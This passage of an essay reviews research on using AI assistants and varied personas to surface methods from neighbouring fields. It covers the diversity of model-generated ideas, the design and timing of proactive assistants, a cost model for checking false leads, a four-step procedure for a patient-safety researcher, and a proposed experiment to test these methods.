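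Deng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, each session answered as a different, randomly chosen person, such as an award-winning ink chemist or a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. This raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, the same as for people. Personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs reached only 164. But each ordinary persona kept its session closer to one theme, and the rate of new categories fell from 1.02 to 0.88.

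The second remedy was to have the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then describe the ideas in full. This raised the rate to 1.35. Using both remedies gave the widest range. In groups of 83, the model covered 240 combinations and people covered 196. People who followed the same steps did no better than people who did not.

Other methods also increase diversity. Terwiesch and colleagues came close to the diversity of human ideas by pooling ideas from several companies' models. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect*, writers given story plots from ten varied AI personas wrote stories as diverse as those of writers without AI.

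These experiments concern products and stories, and a varied list is not necessarily useful. Random personas are also a slow way to reach a particular field. If the patient safety researcher picked ten of 200 fields at random, she would have a 5% chance of including ecology. Deng and colleagues suggest choosing personas that start a session somewhere the others don't reach. For her, these would be people who handle similar data for quite different purposes.

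### What models propose to study

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other.

The models chose from a narrow range of subjects unless someone directed them. In one area, research on automating research, Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents write as many proposals as there were papers. The papers covered 200 tasks, but the proposals covered only 36 when the agents chose for themselves. Showing the agents a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, with the share of papers on each, raised the number only to 39. Assigning each agent a topic raised it to 125, and letting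 agents read earlier proposals as well raised it to 192.

This evidence comes from one model in one area, but it suggests that a researcher should name fields and ask about each one instead of asking an open question and hoping for variety. It also supports Hanson's plan of going through the fields systematically.

Even with a direction, the agents matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches, which are usually what a researcher hopes to get from a neighbouring field.

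To check whether some proposals that matched no paper were good ideas that everyone had overlooked, eleven reviewers rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave unmatched proposals 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72 for unmatched papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weaker directions, not missed opportunities.

That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find good ideas among a model's stranger suggestions, but it isn't decisive. The published papers had an advantage, because researchers had presumably dropped the ideas that failed. Most of the six models were small and cheap. A low average also matters less to a researcher who needs only one good suggestion and can reject the bad ones quickly.

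### Raising a question without pressing it

If most unusual suggestions are weak, an assistant that volunteers them needs some restraint. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* proposes that an assistant should intervene only as strongly as its understanding of the situation justifies. It classifies actions by how well founded the assistant's understanding is and by how far they commit the user to a course that is hard to reverse. An assistant that understands little may still ask a question or gather information, but it is dangerous for it to act decisively.

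On this view, limiting when an assistant can make suggestions is less important than limiting whether it can act on them. An unrequested suggestion does little harm if the user can ignore it. Suppose the patient safety researcher's assistant finds that twenty kinds of error appear only once. It could tell her that ecologists use such counts to estimate the number of unseen species and ask whether a similar estimate would help. It shouldn't add the estimate to her paper and rewrite the conclusions, because it doesn't know how the hospital collected the reports.

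The essay also warns that small steps can add up. An assistant that brings up ecology in every reply could draw the researcher into a long detour without doing anything irreversible.

The essay doesn't test any of these arguments. Its advice is also easy to mistake for advice to be vague. An assistant can name the exact field it means even when it is unsure whether that field is relevant, and in experiments, users wanted that precision.

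### Assistants that speak first

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor to use for a week. For each AI "partner" they set up, the employees chose a role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and described when it should step in. When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag with its name appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

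The writers ignored 58% of the 1,100 tags without seeing the suggestions behind them, so this doesn't mean the suggestions were bad. Several said they already knew what to write next. The writers rated the help 8.1 out of 10 on average, and some suggestions connected distant subjects. One writer had never related databases to memory leaks, a kind of programming fault, until a partner made the link. But the writers had chosen their partners by imagining what help they would need, so someone who would never think of ecology would be unlikely to create an ecologist.

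The partners phrased their suggestions as questions, and most writers liked this because it left them in control. The questions failed when writers lacked the knowledge to answer them. One complained that hinting at a gap was no use, because "you actually have to tell me what I missed". Users of *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant for daily life, similarly preferred concrete information, such as arrival times, to being asked whether they needed help. The patient safety researcher's assistant should therefore name "species richness" and explain it, rather than ask whether she has considered other perspectives.

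Timing also affects how people respond to an assistant's suggestions. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional programmers who used an assistant that offered to improve their code. The programmers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they had saved a finished piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those that appeared just after they had rejected an AI edit. Only 27% of the programmers rated the suggestions as reliable, but some said the assistant had caught errors they had overlooked. One had been following a library's own guide and had not realised that a loading step could fail.

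In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people playing a game disliked an assistant's interruptions, though they rarely objected to what it told them. In a research project, the best time for an assistant to point out what has been overlooked may be when someone has just finished a plan or a draft and can still change course.

Over eight weeks, Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues (2026), in *Omakase*, sent 28 computer scientists 383 emails recommending papers. The median click-through rate was 9%, and 12 people never clicked on anything or edited the document that described their interests. Most of those 12 had still read the emails, and eight of the 13 researchers interviewed called the recommendations helpful. They wanted suggestions they could act on in their current projects, and tended to skim papers of more general interest.

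The final version of the system reads a researcher's project document, works out questions to ask about the literature, and turns the answers into suggested actions. In a test with 11 people, some of the questions were ones they might not have thought of. But such a system could easily become narrower as it learns what users like. If it learned from clicks, for example, it might stop suggesting distant fields. The first version was also narrow, since it recommended only the papers most similar to those the researcher had listed, which would exclude the ecologists' paper.

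*PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supplying considerations that a user has not mentioned. A model trained on successful conversations proposes them, and a second step limits how many reach the answer. With one small model, the system raised the average score from 2.93 to 4.03 out of 5 on medical questions and from 2.24 to 2.84 on programming problems. GPT-5 gave the scores using criteria that rewarded covering such gaps, so the gains partly reflect the match between the criteria and the system's purpose. The second step also favours considerations that the model rates as likely. This suits common omissions, such as forgetting to ask about a patient's other medicines, but an unlikely link, such as one between nurses and beetles, would rank low.

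### What false leads cost

Nobody has measured how often an assistant's suggestions of neighbouring fields turn out to matter. Suppose that one in 20 does, and that checking each takes 10 minutes. A researcher would then spend 200 minutes on average to find a useful one, but would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding nothing useful in the first 200 minutes.

| Share of suggestions that matter | Average time per useful find | Suggestions to check for a 90% chance of at least one |
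|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 50 minutes | 11 |
| 1 in 20 | 200 minutes | 45 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 minutes | 230 |

Checking an assistant's suggestions is worthwhile if a useful find is worth more than the average time it takes to get one. If each suggestion takes ten minutes to check and one in 20 is useful, a find must be worth at least 200 minutes. A find would rarely be worth that much for a routine report due tomorrow. For someone about to spend a year on a project, a method that saves two eight-hour days (960 minutes) would justify checking suggestions even if only one in 96 were useful. A find is worth less if a reviewer would have pointed out the same method a month later, because only the improvement over what would have happened anyway counts.

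A quick first look can shorten the search. Suppose the patient safety researcher spends one minute on each of 20 suggestions and can discard 15 of the 19 useless ones. She then checks the remaining five properly, for a total of 70 minutes instead of 200. But she may also discard the useful one, since a paper about beetle traps looks irrelevant at first glance. If that happens half the time, the search takes 65 minutes on average and yields half a find. Checking everything is then better if a find is worth more than 270 minutes of her time. Quick rejection therefore makes sense when the likely gains are small, but someone looking for a method that could change the whole project should be slower to dismiss strange suggestions.

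These figures assume that ten minutes is enough to recognise a false lead, but rare, convincing mistakes can waste more time than all the ordinary checking. If one suggestion in 200 leads the researcher to waste a 40-hour week, that adds an average of 12 minutes per suggestion and raises the time per useful find from 200 minutes to 440.

### A procedure for one problem

The patient safety researcher could combine these findings in four steps.

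1. Restate the problem without the field's vocabulary. She might write: "I have sorted 400 observations into 60 categories. Twenty categories appear once and ten appear twice. What could I learn from these counts that I haven't asked about?" It helps to write several versions, because each one leaves something out. Another might describe people who decide whether to report their own mistakes, which could lead to research on surveys about embarrassing subjects. Kulikowski's small test of descriptions without field-specific terms gives this step some support, but nobody has tested whether researchers can write such descriptions of their own problems.

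2. Ask which fields study problems with this structure and what they call them. The assistant might mention ecologists, who estimate "species richness", or linguists, who estimate how many words an author knew but never used. She can then search for those terms. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as GPT-5 finding an equivalent of Zhivotovskiy's theorem in another field. Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, recommend something similar. In their imagined conversation, an assistant reports which fields dominate the search results, and the researcher asks for related literatures and for less-cited papers from outside those fields. They expect search by meaning to reach papers that share no words with the query, but ordinary search tools did this poorly in Jung and colleagues' test, so asking for the other field's terms is safer.

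3. Vary the models and perspectives. She could put the restated problem to assistants from two or three companies, and in separate sessions ask how a software tester, an insurance analyst and a field biologist would approach it. Within each session, she could ask for short suggestions first, have the assistant make them more different, and only then ask for details. Experiments show that these changes make ideas more varied, though not that they make anyone more likely to find a useful field.

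4. Check the promising suggestions with a person from the field. An ecologist or statistician would ask how she sorted the reports, because the estimate depends heavily on the kinds seen once. If five of the twenty were really misfiled examples of common kinds, the estimate of unseen kinds would fall from 20 to 15² / (2 × 10), or about 11. The expert might also doubt that staff report errors at random. No experiment supports this step directly, but it addresses the convincing mistakes that ten minutes of reading may not expose. The expert may also suggest a better method than the one the assistant found.

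Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The first three steps would take perhaps an hour, and most of the work would be checking the suggestions. She could reduce that work by having a model rank the suggestions against her restated problem, which worked well in Jung and colleagues' test.

### Leaving out a field on purpose

A fair test of these methods needs projects for which someone already knows the answer. The experimenters could collect recent papers whose authors solved a problem with a method from another field, and ask each team to describe its project as it stood before they knew of the method. A specialist would remove any hints of the method from the description. Other researchers from the team's home field would get the description and the data, and spend a day planning the analysis.

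The experimenters would randomly assign each participant to use a search engine, an assistant however they like, an assistant they are told to ask "What am I missing?", an assistant that suggests fields unprompted, or the four-step procedure. They would count how many people in each group found the left-out field and included its method in their plan.

The experimenters must not tell participants that a field is missing, since that would turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown. Each person could take part properly only once, because afterwards they would know what to look for, so the test would need many participants. If 10% of people find the field with one tool and 25% with another, the experimenters need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would require about 500 researchers.

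The assistants must not know the answer from the finished paper either. *IdeaTaste* and *INSPIRE* set a precedent by letting agents search only literature from before a cut-off date. The experimenters should also choose unpublished projects or papers that appeared after the models were trained.

Screen recordings would distinguish participants who failed because they never saw the field's name from those who saw it and moved on. Better search or more varied suggestions could help the first group, but the second would need clearer explanations or more willingness to follow up an odd lead.

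The experimenters should also include projects for which no outside field is known to help, and record how long participants spend on false leads in every project. Otherwise, an assistant that recommended all 199 other fields would get a perfect score for mentioning the right one. Independent experts would need to judge any other fields that participants proposed, because the original team may have overlooked a better one.
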